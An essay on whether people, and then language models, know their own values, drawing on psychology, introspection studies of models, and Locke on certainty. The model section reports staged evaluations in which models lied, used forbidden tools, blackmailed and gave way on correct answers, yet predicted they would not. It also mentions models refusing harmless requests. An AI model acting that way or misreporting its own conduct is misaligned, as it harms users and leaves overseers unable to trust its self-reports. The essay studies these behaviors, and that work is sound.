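The idea that people invent reasons for what they do is older than research on choice blindness. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked why they did something, people look for a plausible cause, much as they would to explain a stranger's behaviour. They are often right, because plausible causes are often the real ones.

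In one of their experiments, people memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon". When later asked to name a detergent, they were more likely to say Tide than people who had not seen those words. Asked why, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. In another experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

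The philosopher Nicholas Silins points out in *The Evil Demon in the Lab* that Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper gives no examples of the shoppers' reasons and never reports that they thought the stockings differed. Some of them may have said that they picked at random, though in many retellings they praise the silkiness of the pair they chose. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that shoppers favoured whichever pair they had looked at last. If so, the shoppers were arguably right to deny that position mattered, but they failed to recognise that the order in which they looked at the stockings did.

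People can be wrong about why they chose something and still be right that they like it. A woman who names Tide because of a word list may still be right that she likes Tide. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more than observers do about their own feelings, evaluations and plans. In *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), Wilson wrote that people must infer the causes of their responses when those causes are unconscious, but have privileged access to them when conscious thought produced the response. He said that the 1977 argument he made with Nisbett had been wrong about the conscious cases.

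Reports of values often include a claim about causes. When the man who has lied for his friends says he did it out of loyalty, he is explaining his conduct as well as describing what he cares about. If he lied because he dreads quarrels, he has made the kind of mistake Nisbett and Wilson describe, and has probably overestimated how much he values loyalty. Wilson's concession helps him only with lies he thought over at the time.

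### Predicting one's own good behaviour

If people's values show partly in their actions, people who know their own values should have some idea of what they will do. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning tested this in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000). About five weeks before a charity sale of daffodils at Cornell University, they asked students whether they would buy a flower. Of those asked, 83% said they would buy at least one, and students, on average, expected 56% of their peers to do so. After the sale, 43% reported having bought one.

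Epley and Dunning found something similar when they asked students how much of a five-dollar payment they would give to charity. On average, the students predicted that they would give $2.44 and that others would give $1.83. Students who really had the choice gave $1.53. In both experiments, people predicted others' behaviour more accurately than their own. Epley and Dunning think this is because people predict others' behaviour from how people generally behave, but predict their own from their intentions.

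In *What We Say and What We Do* (2012), Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues offered participants money that they could keep or give up to spare another person painful electric shocks. People were much less willing to profit from the other person's pain when the choice was hypothetical than when it was real. When the experimenters described the hypothetical situation in more detail, including what the participant stood to gain, people's answers moved closer to what people did in the real one.

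In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?* (2011), Rimma Teper, Michael Inzlicht and Elizabeth Page-Gould found that students underestimated how honestly they would act, whereas the evidence so far seems to confirm Holton's suspicion that people err in their own favour. The researchers gave one group a maths test on a computer with a supposed fault that made the space bar reveal the answer. Another group only read about the test and predicted how often they would cheat. The students who took the test cheated less than the others predicted. They also showed stronger bodily signs of emotion, such as changes in heart rate, which statistically accounted for much of the difference between actual and predicted cheating. They seem to have felt a reluctance to cheat that the other group did not foresee.

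The results are compatible if people tend to predict their behaviour without considering how the situation will feel. Someone imagining the shocks gives too little weight to the money, and someone imagining the maths test gives too little weight to their unease. In that case, a person can't correct a forecast just by assuming they will behave worse than they expect. Huckleberry Finn would have needed the opposite correction, because he expected to betray Jim and couldn't.

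A wrong prediction is weaker evidence about values than it first seems. Some of the Cornell students may have forgotten the sale or had no cash on them, and buying a daffodil is a poor test of most people's moral character. Teper and her colleagues also compared different groups of people, so their results show that predictions were wrong on average, but not how badly any one person misjudged themselves. The shock experiment is harder to explain away, because it involved something most people say they care about a great deal, and forgetting can't explain the result.

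### What other people can see

Asking one's friends may help more with some traits than others. Simine Vazire's *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010) compared students' ratings of their own personalities with ratings by their friends and by people they had just met, and checked all three against tests and behaviour in the laboratory. The students were the best judges of how anxious they were, but their friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity. All three groups judged talkativeness about equally well.

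Vazire's explanation is that people know more than others do about their own traits when those traits are hard to see from outside, but lose this advantage when a trait is so desirable that they can't judge themselves calmly. She didn't study values, which are both hard to see and desirable. The man's dread of deserting a friend is hidden from everyone else, as anxiety is. But loyalty is also a quality he would like to have, and his friends may remember more clearly the times he let them down. His friends are hardly neutral, though, because they benefited from his lies. The people he deceived would probably describe him differently if they knew what he had done.

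Many people would hesitate to accept a friend's account of their values over their own. One source of this reluctance is what the psychologist Emily Pronin calls the introspection illusion, the tendency to give too much weight to introspection when judging oneself, but not when judging others. In *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior* (2007), she and Matthew Kugler studied how people decide whether someone is biased. Participants judged others mostly by their behavior, but judged themselves by looking for biased thoughts or motives. Finding none, they concluded that they were less biased than most people.

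It might be reasonable for people to give their own thoughts more weight than other people's when judging bias, because they can examine only their own. To test this, Pronin and Kugler let some participants learn what another person had been thinking, but these participants still gave that person's thoughts less weight than the person did. Participants stopped claiming to be less biased than their peers only after reading about how much unconscious processes influence people's judgement and actions.

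A man who holds liberal opinions but crosses the road to avoid people of another race is likely to misjudge his own values. If he examines his thoughts as he crosses, he may find only a wish to walk in the sun. If he saw a neighbour cross every time, he would conclude that the neighbour was avoiding people of that race. To judge himself the same way, he would have to count how often he crosses and note who is approaching when he does.

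### What kind of mistake is it?

At least three explanations would fit the results of the choice blindness experiments: participants may not have known their own values, their values may have changed, or they may not have been paying much attention to a form. Of the evidence above, these experiments seem to give the most dramatic support to the view that people don't know what they value, but only the first explanation would support it.

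Inattention certainly explains part of the result. People normally have good reason to trust a page they have just filled in, and misreading a statement is far more common than having the page secretly altered. Silins counts a judgement about one's own mind as introspective only if one makes it at least partly in a way that nobody else could. Someone who glances at the clipboard and concludes that she favours surveillance is using evidence that the experimenter can see equally well. Her mistake is therefore a poor test of introspection, although it suggests that she didn't consult her own opinion before answering.

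People may do this without realising it. Silins discusses a study by Brian Wansink and colleagues in which diners ate from soup bowls that secretly refilled. They ate 73% more than other diners but said they felt about as full, perhaps because they judged by the soup left in the bowl. Critics have found serious faults in much of Wansink's other work, so this study is only suggestive.

But inattention doesn't explain everything. Participants in the park read the reversed statement aloud, heard the experimenter repeat it, and then argued for it. Hall and colleagues observe that if people have strong gut feelings about such questions, defending the opposite view should have felt wrong. A moment's carelessness also wouldn't explain ratings that were still different a week later.

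The participants probably did have real opinions to begin with. In Strandberg's experiments, people gave much the same rating a week later when the tablet had not changed their answer, and Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that half of all Swedes have no views on the most prominent moral questions of the day. The participants' opinions seem to have been stable in ordinary life, partly because nobody normally tells people that they said the opposite. When participants were told this, they treated the false answer as a fact about themselves and interpreted it, as Carruthers and others think people do with their real behaviour.

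An opinion about surveillance is also not quite a value. Most people care about both privacy and safety, so they could sincerely argue for either side. A participant who defended a ban and then its opposite may have cared about both throughout and been unsure only how to rank them. Hall and colleagues also suggest that the results may reveal a flexibility that isn't always a fault. The Argentine results fit this too. Government supporters were better at catching alterations to statements about social programmes and the distribution of wealth, and opponents were better with statements about corruption, which in each case were the issues their side cared about most.

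But the man with the disloyal conscience wants to know the ranking. The experiments give him little reason to doubt that he cares about both loyalty and honesty, so he can be fairly sure of that. They give him much more reason to doubt his ranking of the two, especially if he has only ever stated it in words.

Silins warns against drawing more sweeping conclusions from such errors. People can be unreliable about some of their values and still reliable about others, just as a newspaper that misspells names can still be a good source on whether there has been an earthquake. A parent may have no idea whether she values welfare above personal integrity and still know that she values her daughter's happiness for its own sake.

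Carruthers, one of the sceptics Silins answers, draws on patients who have had the main connection between the two halves of their brain surgically cut. These patients sometimes confabulate explanations of their own behaviour, and the explanations seem as obvious to them as real reasons seem to anyone. Carruthers concludes that nobody has grounds, from their own point of view, for thinking that they observe their attitudes directly. Silins replies that these patients differ from other people in ways that may matter, and that evidence can mislead in one case and still be good evidence in general. For example, if a wall looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red, even though lighting occasionally makes a white wall look the same.

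Silins also denies that confabulation shows a lack of introspection. By his definition, Katherine introspects when she imagines holding a newborn and interprets her happiness, even if she interprets it incorrectly, because only she can start from that feeling. This is a good defence of the claim he mainly wants to protect, that people introspect. It is less reassuring to someone who wants to know whether their introspection is accurate, because on his account a person can introspect and still reach a false conclusion about what they value.

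## Do language models know their own values?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. When asked what it values, it usually gives a fluent answer, perhaps about honesty or concern for the user. Researchers can check these answers more thoroughly than a person's, because they can put the same model in the same situation many times, change its habits with more training, and alter the internal calculations that produce its answers.

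Most of the studies test whether a model can predict its own behaviour, which is only part of knowing what it values. Suppose a model often abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Even if it accurately predicted how often it would do this, the prediction would not show whether it cares more about pleasing people than about the truth, or whether it ought to give way. Values also involve feeling, and nobody has established whether language models feel anything.

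### Where a fluent answer could come from

Language models learn from text that includes a great deal about AI assistants. A model could learn how assistants generally behave and then repeat that description in the first person. A new bank clerk who says on his first morning that he would never approve a friend's loan without checks may likewise be repeating what he knows clerks are supposed to say, and any of his colleagues would have given the same answer.

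To check whether a model's answer is about itself in particular, researchers can ask it the same question about AI assistants in general. If the general answer predicts the model's behaviour equally well, the answer about itself adds no information specific to that model. They can also ask a second model about the first. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) requires that, to count as introspecting, a model report on itself more accurately than another model could with the same information. Its test case is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. A model that writes a wild sentence and then reports a high temperature may only have inferred it from the sentence, which any other model could do.

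### Nine tests of self-prediction

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) applied such controls to nine behavioural evaluations. Several tested whether a model would misbehave under pressure, for example by lying, using a forbidden tool, breaking an airline's rules for an insistent customer, or blackmailing someone in a staged scenario. Others measured demographic bias in decisions about loans and parole, or how often a model dropped a correct exam answer when the user objected. The study covered nine models from six laboratories. Three of them ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 12 entries in total.

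Each evaluation covered a range of situations, such as exam questions in different subjects. For each situation, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model behaved in a certain way, and asked the model in how many out of 100 similar situations it would do so. They then correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly with the behaviour, and 0 that they were no guide to it.

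| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Models predicted their behaviour better when they could see the exact items, but they did just as well when the question was about AI agents in general. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be chance. The +0.35 is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems, because averaging several models' answers removes some of the random error in each. In a fairer comparison, a single model's answers correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour.

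Models did not predict their own behaviour better than a separate model did when both read the same records either. When models saw how they had behaved in other situations, their predictions had a correlation of +0.19 with their behaviour, compared with +0.28 for the separate model's predictions.

These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because no model would then have anything distinctive to know about itself. In exam accuracy they nearly did, because mostly the same subjects were hard for all of them. They differed much more on the airline test, but it scored only seven situations and showed the models only the opening of a long conversation. The demographic evaluation is a better test because about three-quarters of its measurable variation was specific to particular models, and each model saw all the relevant material. Questions about the model itself and about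 AI agents in general both reached +0.26.

When models saw the exact items, they showed a small hint of self-knowledge. Their answers added a little to what the average behaviour of other models already predicted (a correlation of +0.12 after allowing for that average). Blandfort and Pawar point out that a model could achieve this by reading the items well, without knowing anything about itself. The more powerful models described themselves no better than the smaller ones, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

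### A bias in the model's favour

Models did predict more favourable results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate meant bad behaviour, the rates they predicted for themselves were about 15 percentage points lower, or nine points lower when they could see the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted slightly higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so it is less secure than their main comparisons. They had predicted in advance that models would understate their bad behaviour, and the models did, by as much as 42 points on the forbidden-tool test.

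Like the Cornell students who expected to buy more daffodils than they did, the models were too generous to themselves, but perhaps for a different reason. When Blandfort and Pawar asked "would you", nearly three-quarters of the answers to one version of the question were exactly zero, compared with about half when they asked about a typical assistant. A model that answers zero may be stating a policy, like a person who says "I would never lie to you." Such an answer can be badly wrong as a forecast but might still accurately state what the model's training has taught it to approve. It would then be evidence about the model's judgements even though it misdescribed its conduct. Blandfort and Pawar reasonably conclude that nobody should take "I would not" as reassurance about what a model will do.

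### Training a model on its own record

Perhaps nobody had taught these models about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar tried teaching four models this way. They measured how often each one answered yes to many kinds of question, then trained it to state those rates. All four became better at predicting their answers to kinds of question that were not in the training.

But the same internal parameters produce a model's behaviour and its descriptions of that behaviour, so training that changes one can change the other. Suppose a model says yes to 60% of questions of some kind, and researchers train it to report 60%. If that training also lowers the actual rate to 50%, the report describes the model's old behaviour. Researchers could then train it to report 50%, but that might change the behaviour again. They would have to keep measuring and training until the report matched the behaviour.

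The size of the problem varied between models. Training shifted one measure of behaviour about five times as far in a Llama model as in a Gemma model. In a Qwen model, the predictions after training correlated .95 with its old behaviour and .85 with its new behaviour, as expected if the model was still describing its former self. Blandfort and Pawar give Llama as their example of this, but its predictions correlated less with its old behaviour (.74) than with its new behaviour (.93). Even so, researchers clearly have to measure the behaviour again after training. The training also brought no general improvement on the nine evaluations.

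### Evidence for some self-access

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than a second model can. They trained one model to predict features of its own responses and another to predict the first model's responses. They report that the first model predicted itself better, in experiments with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3. When they changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match. The method worked on simple tasks but failed on more complex ones and on tasks unlike those in training.

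The model may succeed by simulating itself. It starts to work out its response as if given the task, then reports a feature of that response, such as the second word. A defender of the research in the online discussion *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* accepts this as a possible mechanism. Self-simulation resembles the transparency method, because the model considers the task and does not have to examine itself. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training with a Llama model, its accuracy at predicting single responses rose from 46% to 74%, but its descriptions of its general behavior barely improved.

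Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to asking about values. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two condos that differed in five features, such as size and ceiling height. A random number between -100 and +100 determined how much each feature counted for him, so he was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the numbers.

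The researchers asked the models how heavily they would weigh each feature, in separate conversations where the models could not look back at any choices. The reported weights correlated .54 with those that best explained GPT-4o's choices, and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. For versions of the models without the training, the correlations were only .10 and -.01, so common sense cannot explain the result. After the models practiced reporting weights for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half were .74 and .75. The best result Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about .80.

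The practice also helped with 100 new characters, whose preferences the models supplied themselves. GPT-4o's correlation rose from .46 to .71, and the smaller model's from .40 to .70. This result is harder to interpret because the preferences were no longer random. A model's ideas about what Jean Valjean would want in a cereal could guide both its choices and its description of them.

The man who lied for his friends wanted to know whether loyalty or honesty counts for more, and weights record that kind of priority. But these weights belonged to characters the models were playing, and the choices were about things like condos and refrigerators. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspected at all, since training on the choices might also have taught them to state matching weights.

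The two studies can both be right. A weight for ceiling height affects every choice Macbeth makes, but the rate at which a model gives way on chemistry questions is measured across many conversations, and the model may have no record of it while answering one question. Blandfort and Pawar offer a similar explanation as a hypothesis.

### Reporting a planted thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, tested models' self-reports by changing what the reports were supposed to describe. As a model runs, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations while it read text in capital letters, subtracted its activations for a comparison text, and used the difference to represent "all caps". Lindsey then added this difference to the model's activations during an unrelated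 conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the experiments, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected it in the right place and at the right strength. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), they almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. They also noticed the concept before writing anything that could have revealed it to them. The paper also reports that other researchers have since trained models to detect such injections with up to 95.5% accuracy.

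Another of Lindsey's experiments resembled the altered surveys in Sweden. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply, and the model then called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. It therefore seems to have relied on its earlier activations, whereas many of the people in the Swedish park apparently relied on what was written on the page.

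Lindsey calls models' ability to notice planted concepts highly unreliable and warns that they may invent further details about what they notice. Even if the ability were reliable, it would tell us little about values, because a planted concept is temporary, like a feeling.

### Access without self-monitoring

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model must have privileged access, which means that its report depends on its internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. It must also perform second-order computation, which means representing something about its own states, for example that its answer was a guess. Merely using those states isn't enough to meet the second condition, since a model uses them for everything it does.

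The table applies both conditions to the main studies. The last row applies them to Blandfort and Pawar's work, which Singh and colleagues do not discuss.

| Study | What the model reports | Privileged access | Second-order computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A feature of its next response | Met | Not shown, since it could be simulating the response |
| Plunkett and colleagues | The weights behind its choices | Probably met, since the prompt and common sense don't supply them | Not shown, since it could have stored the weights as facts |
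| Lindsey | A planted concept | Met by design | Not shown, since it could be noticing only that something is unusual |
| Blandfort and Pawar | How often it behaves in some way | Not shown, since general questions work as well | Not tested |

Singh and colleagues tested this doubt about Lindsey's result by using prompts to push models towards a concept without editing their activations. Four openly available models often reported an injection, even when told to distinguish injections from prompts. This suggests that they detected something odd without knowing what kind of oddity it was. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the models Lindsey used, so their finding casts doubt on Lindsey's result without refuting it.

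Singh and colleagues also re-examined a study by Ji-An and colleagues that appeared to show models reading their own reactions to moral situations. The models had to sort sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" by the internal activity the sentences produced. When Singh and colleagues arranged the categories so that they no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than they would have by always choosing the more common category. In the original study, the models had probably been judging the sentences rather than reading their own internal activity.

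The second condition matters less than the first to someone deciding whether to trust a model's account of its values. A model that had stored accurate facts about its own priorities would fail the second condition but still be worth asking about them. Singh and colleagues criticize claims of a special capacity for self-inspection, but they accept that self-knowledge through inference is easier to achieve.

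### The effect of asking

A model's state may also change when someone asks about it. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied feeling-like states such as happiness and interest in eight fairly small models. They estimated each state from the model's activations and asked the model to rate it from 0 to 9. Asking for a rating shifted the estimate sharply, and so did asking about the length of the previous reply. The ratings matched the state after the question much better than the one before it.

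This is close to the objection that people who ask themselves what they believe may form the belief on the spot. When the researchers altered one of the models' internal states directly, the rating usually moved in the expected direction, so the ratings did draw on those states. But a rating of one state was often more closely related to the estimate for another state than to the estimate for the state it was meant to describe. Martorell and Bianchi did not study values, so their results are only a reason to suspect that questions about values could have a similar effect.

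### What people see in a model

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model knows in which situations it will behave badly. A model might fail that test and still know, for example, that it is more cautious than most. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' descriptions of themselves with people's impressions of them. Earlier researchers had mostly given models personality tests designed for humans, which may measure the wrong things. Contreras wrote 300 items about habits that are known to vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and gave each item to each model 30 times.

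The answers were very consistent and fell into five broad traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to everyday requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same traits. On average, the models' self-descriptions correlated only .09 with the human ratings. The raters were picking up real differences, since their ratings correlated .51 with those of a panel of three language models. The mismatch was most striking for caution, the trait people agreed about most, where the correlation between their ratings and the models' self-descriptions was -.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

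The partial exception was wordiness, at .40, but with only 25 models even that could be chance. Self-described wordiness was also a poor guide to how many words a model wrote. On a trait roughly like being a responsive assistant, self-description agreed more closely with the panel of language models (.53) than with people (.18). Contreras treats this as suggestive. If it holds up, researchers who use one model to check another's self-description could find that the two agree when people would not.

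### Accurate reports and good values

Models could improve at all of this without having better values. A model could correctly predict how often it would mislead a customer and still do it, like the mother who says openly that she runs her son's life.

A model can also describe itself correctly without having self-knowledge. Lindsey gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models. This is true, but the model may say it only because it was trained to. A model's statement that it values honesty could be true in the same way. To find out, researchers would have to change how much the model valued honesty and see whether its answer changed too. Plunkett and colleagues did something like this with preferences about condos, but none of these studies did it with honesty.

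Anthropic writes in its published constitution for the Claude models that training is imperfect and could leave a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values without the model being aware of it. Anthropic concludes that people should, for now, keep the ability to oversee and correct its models, and it asks Claude not to undermine that oversight even when Claude is confident in its reasoning.

The evidence on self-reports suggests that asking a model about its values would be a poor way to find out whether training had given it worse values than other models, because its answers might well sound like theirs. The evidence does not show how often training produces flawed values, or how reliably the people in charge would recognise them. They could learn more by measuring what the model does, but they would still need a standard for judging its behaviour, and their own values could be mistaken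 too.

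## Is a strong feeling of being right evidence of being right?

When people can't settle by argument whether their values are right, they often rely on how sure they feel. A man who has lied for his friends for twenty years might admit that he can't prove loyalty matters more than honesty, but say he has never been surer of anything. Whether his certainty is evidence that it does depends on how often people feel that sure when they are wrong.

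### Locke's argument against enthusiasm

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke famously argued that feeling sure of a belief is no reason at all to think it true. He made the argument in a chapter on "enthusiasm" that he added to the fourth edition in 1700. The word then meant a mistaken conviction of being directly inspired by God. Boespflug and Pasnau explain in *Locke on Enthusiasm* that English writers aimed the charge above all at the Quakers, who followed what they called an inner light and refused to swear oaths or take off their hats as a sign of respect.

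Locke first says we can recognize people who love truth for its own sake because they never hold a claim more firmly than their proofs warrant. Asking them doesn't help, because everybody claims to love truth. If the evidence makes a claim only fairly likely and a person is certain of it, the extra certainty must come from something other than the evidence, such as vanity or a wish that the claim were true.

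Set out in steps, his argument against the enthusiasts runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody should believe a claim more firmly than their grounds for it warrant.
2. People can either judge a claim for themselves, because it is self-evident or they have proofs of it, or accept it on someone's word.
3. Enthusiasts have not judged their claims for themselves. If they had, they would not need a revelation.
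4. They therefore rely on God's word, and need grounds for thinking that it was God who spoke.
5. The only grounds they offer are that they feel completely sure.
6. Feeling sure can't show that God spoke, because people feel equally sure of claims that contradict each other.
7. Enthusiasts therefore believe more firmly than their grounds warrant.

Locke finds the fifth step circular. Enthusiasts believe the claim because they think God revealed it, and they think God revealed it because they believe it so firmly. In his words, "they are sure, because they are sure". They compare themselves to someone who sees the sun at noon and needs no proof that it is shining. Locke replies that a person can feel a strong inclination without perceiving who or what put it there.

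Locke argues that conviction is not a sign of inspiration, because zealots of opposing parties all have it. If it were a sign, God would have inspired them all, and contradictory claims would all be true. "Crooked things may be as stiff and inflexible as straight," he writes. St Paul wrongly believed he was doing right when he persecuted the Christians. Locke therefore wants people to test their convictions by something "extrinsical to the persuasions themselves", which for a supposed revelation means reason, Scripture or a miracle. He notes that even Gideon asked for a sign after an angel had sent him to deliver Israel.

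Most of this also applies to people who never mention God. Someone who says "my conscience tells me" needs a reason to think their conscience is right in this case, and the strength of the feeling isn't one.

### Locke's own certainties

Robert Barclay, the Quakers' leading theologian, held that inward illumination is "evident and clear of itself" and compels a well-disposed mind to agree, just as basic truths of logic do. Nobody asks for outside evidence that a statement and its denial can't both be true, so he saw no reason to ask for it for inward illumination. Boespflug and Pasnau think this answer deserves more respect than Locke gave it.

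Locke replies that self-evident claims have a special kind of content. Anyone who thinks about them can see how the ideas fit together, and nobody can see in this way that the Second Coming is near. But his reason for trusting our grasp of self-evident claims is that such knowledge is irresistible and forces itself on the mind like bright sunshine. In 1695, the year he announced his plan for the chapter, he wrote in a letter that the teaching of the Gospel had appeared to him clearer than the noonday sun. Boespflug and Pasnau conclude that every theory of knowledge runs into this problem sooner or later, and that the enthusiasts meet it at the start. The philosopher Anne Conway, who became a Quaker late in life, was troubled that learned people disagreed about which inspirations were genuine. She prayed for the discernment to tell them apart, but she would still have had to trust the answer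 she received.

So Locke can't demand an outside check on everything, because each check would need another. The demand seems fair when there is a particular reason to distrust a kind of certainty, and his opposed zealots provide one. Few people are sincerely certain that contradictions are true, but many are certain that honesty matters more than loyalty. Locke's sixth step does little to undermine moral claims that have almost no sincere opponents, such as the claim that it is wrong to torture a child for fun.

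### What certainty is worth

Locke also goes too far when he says that the strength of a persuasion is no evidence at all. People are sometimes sure and wrong, but a feeling of certainty can still be evidence even if it sometimes misleads. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more often people feel sure when they are right than when they are wrong.

A likelihood ratio answers it. This is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To find the new odds that the claim is true, one multiplies the old odds by the ratio:

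odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a woman feels sure of 90% of her moral opinions that are right and 60% of those that are wrong. If she has 100 right opinions and 100 wrong ones, she feels sure of 90 right ones and 60 wrong ones, so 60% of the opinions she feels sure of are right. Her certainty therefore raises the probability that an opinion is right from 50% to 60%. If other evidence made an opinion only 20% likely to be right, her certainty would raise that to about 27%.

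Her doubts are better evidence than her certainty. She feels unsure of 10 right opinions and 40 wrong ones, so only 20% of the opinions she doubts are right. Someone who is nearly always sure should therefore take their rare doubts seriously.

The intensity of the feeling makes no difference by itself. If a person felt overwhelmingly sure of 99% of her right opinions and 99% of her wrong ones, the feeling would be worthless as evidence. For her certainty to raise the probability that an opinion is right from 50% to 90%, she would have to feel sure nine times as often when she is right as when she is wrong, for example about 90% of her right opinions and only 10% of her wrong ones.

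She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If she has already weighed her reasons and feels sure only because of them, the feeling is not additional evidence. It adds something only if it reflects evidence she has left out, perhaps because she can't put it into words.

These percentages are invented. Measuring the real ones would require a list of correct answers to moral questions, and people who disagree about morality would dispute the list.

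### Camps that are equally sure

Even without such a list, we can use disagreement among convinced people to set an upper limit on how reliable conviction is. Suppose 300 people are convinced that they know when it is wrong to kill an animal for food. A hundred say always, a hundred say only when the animal suffers, and a hundred say never. At most one of these answers can be true, so at most 100 of the 300 people are right. In general, if *k* equally large camps of convinced people hold incompatible views, at most 1 in *k* of these people is right, and possibly none are.

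If the same share of each view's supporters feel sure, certainty is equally common among people who are right and people who are wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and Locke is correct that certainty is no evidence on that question. Certainty would be evidence if people felt sure more often when their view was right. Suppose each of the three views has 100 supporters, and 90 of them feel sure if their view is right but only 60 if it is wrong. Then 90 of the 210 people who feel sure are right, or 43%, compared with a third of all supporters.

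The limit applies to convinced people as a group. One of them may have excellent reasons that the others lack, and be entitled to more confidence than the average. But she has to point to those reasons, because everyone in the other camps can point to their certainty too. (Whether she should be less confident simply because equally well-informed people disagree with her is a further question.)

### Feeling clear and feeling correct

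"Certain" can describe at least two feelings. In 2007 the psychologists John Petrocelli, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker distinguished attitude clarity, the sense of knowing what one's attitude is, from attitude correctness, the sense that it is the right attitude to have. People felt clearer about an attitude after stating it repeatedly, and more sure it was correct after learning that others shared it. Repeating an opinion doesn't make it true, but other people's agreement may be some evidence for it if they didn't all get the opinion from the same place.

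Feeling clear about an attitude differs from feeling that it is correct, much as knowing one's values differs from having good ones. *Values and attitude certainty* (Blankenship, Kane and Machacek, 2022) reports three studies in which people who saw an attitude as based on their important values felt clearer about it, but did not feel more correct. That seems sensible, because a man who traces his lies to loyalty understands his own position better but has learned nothing about whether loyalty should come first.

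A feeling of correctness also affects how people treat their opponents. In *Attitude Certainty and Conflict Style*, people who thought their attitude was the right one to have tended to send competitive messages to someone who disagreed, while people who were merely clear about their attitude did not. Locke had expected this, because he thought a person who has forced a belief on himself would be quick to force it on others.

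The psychologist Linda Skitka studies a kind of certainty she calls moral conviction, which she measures by asking people how far their position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs. A football fan may feel strongly about a rival team without any moral conviction. In 2005 Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis reported that people with more moral conviction about an issue wanted more distance from those who disagreed, even after accounting for other measures of how strong their attitudes were.

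According to Decety, Cohen and Cao (2025), in *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, people experience their moral convictions as absolute, objective and universal. People on opposite sides of an issue can both have this experience, so it is not a sign that a view really is objective. They also say that American liberals and conservatives alike are more likely to share articles on highly moralised issues, even false ones, and that people with strong moral convictions are reluctant to look for information that might correct them. This reluctance would bring the likelihood ratio closer to 1, since someone who avoids contrary evidence will stay sure whether they are right or wrong.

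Decety and colleagues grant that moral conviction also gives people the courage to oppose injustice even when they suffer for it. That is a good reason to be glad some people have it, but courage doesn't show which convictions are true, because persecutors can be brave too.

### Sudden insight

Psychologists can check how informative a feeling is by using puzzles whose answers they already know. *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* (Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues, 2016) reports four experiments in which people solved verbal and visual problems and said whether each solution had come to them in a sudden insight or through step-by-step analysis. The insights were more often right in all four experiments. Salvi and colleagues suggest that an insight reaches consciousness only when the unconscious work is complete, whereas people analysing a problem may run short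 of time and guess.

*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports that on one kind of word puzzle, 63% of insight answers were right, compared with 38% of analytic ones. On a harder kind, the figures were 38% and 19%, so insight answers were twice as likely to be right as analytic ones, but most were still wrong.

Wrong answers can also feel right. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* describes experiments in which people saw words on a theme, then solved anagrams that looked as if they would spell another word on that theme but didn't. Many felt an "aha" at the wrong word, though false insights tended to be weaker than true ones. *Insight Is Not in the Problem* (Webb, Little and Cropper, 2016) cites Janet Metcalfe's earlier finding that people often felt very close to a solution just before giving a plausible wrong answer.

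A feeling of being right about a claim can also come from something unrelated to it. In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge statements such as "Lithium is the lightest of metals", sometimes with a key word scrambled. People who solved the anagram rated the statement as more likely to be true, whether or not it was, and the effect was strongest when solving it gave them an aha moment.

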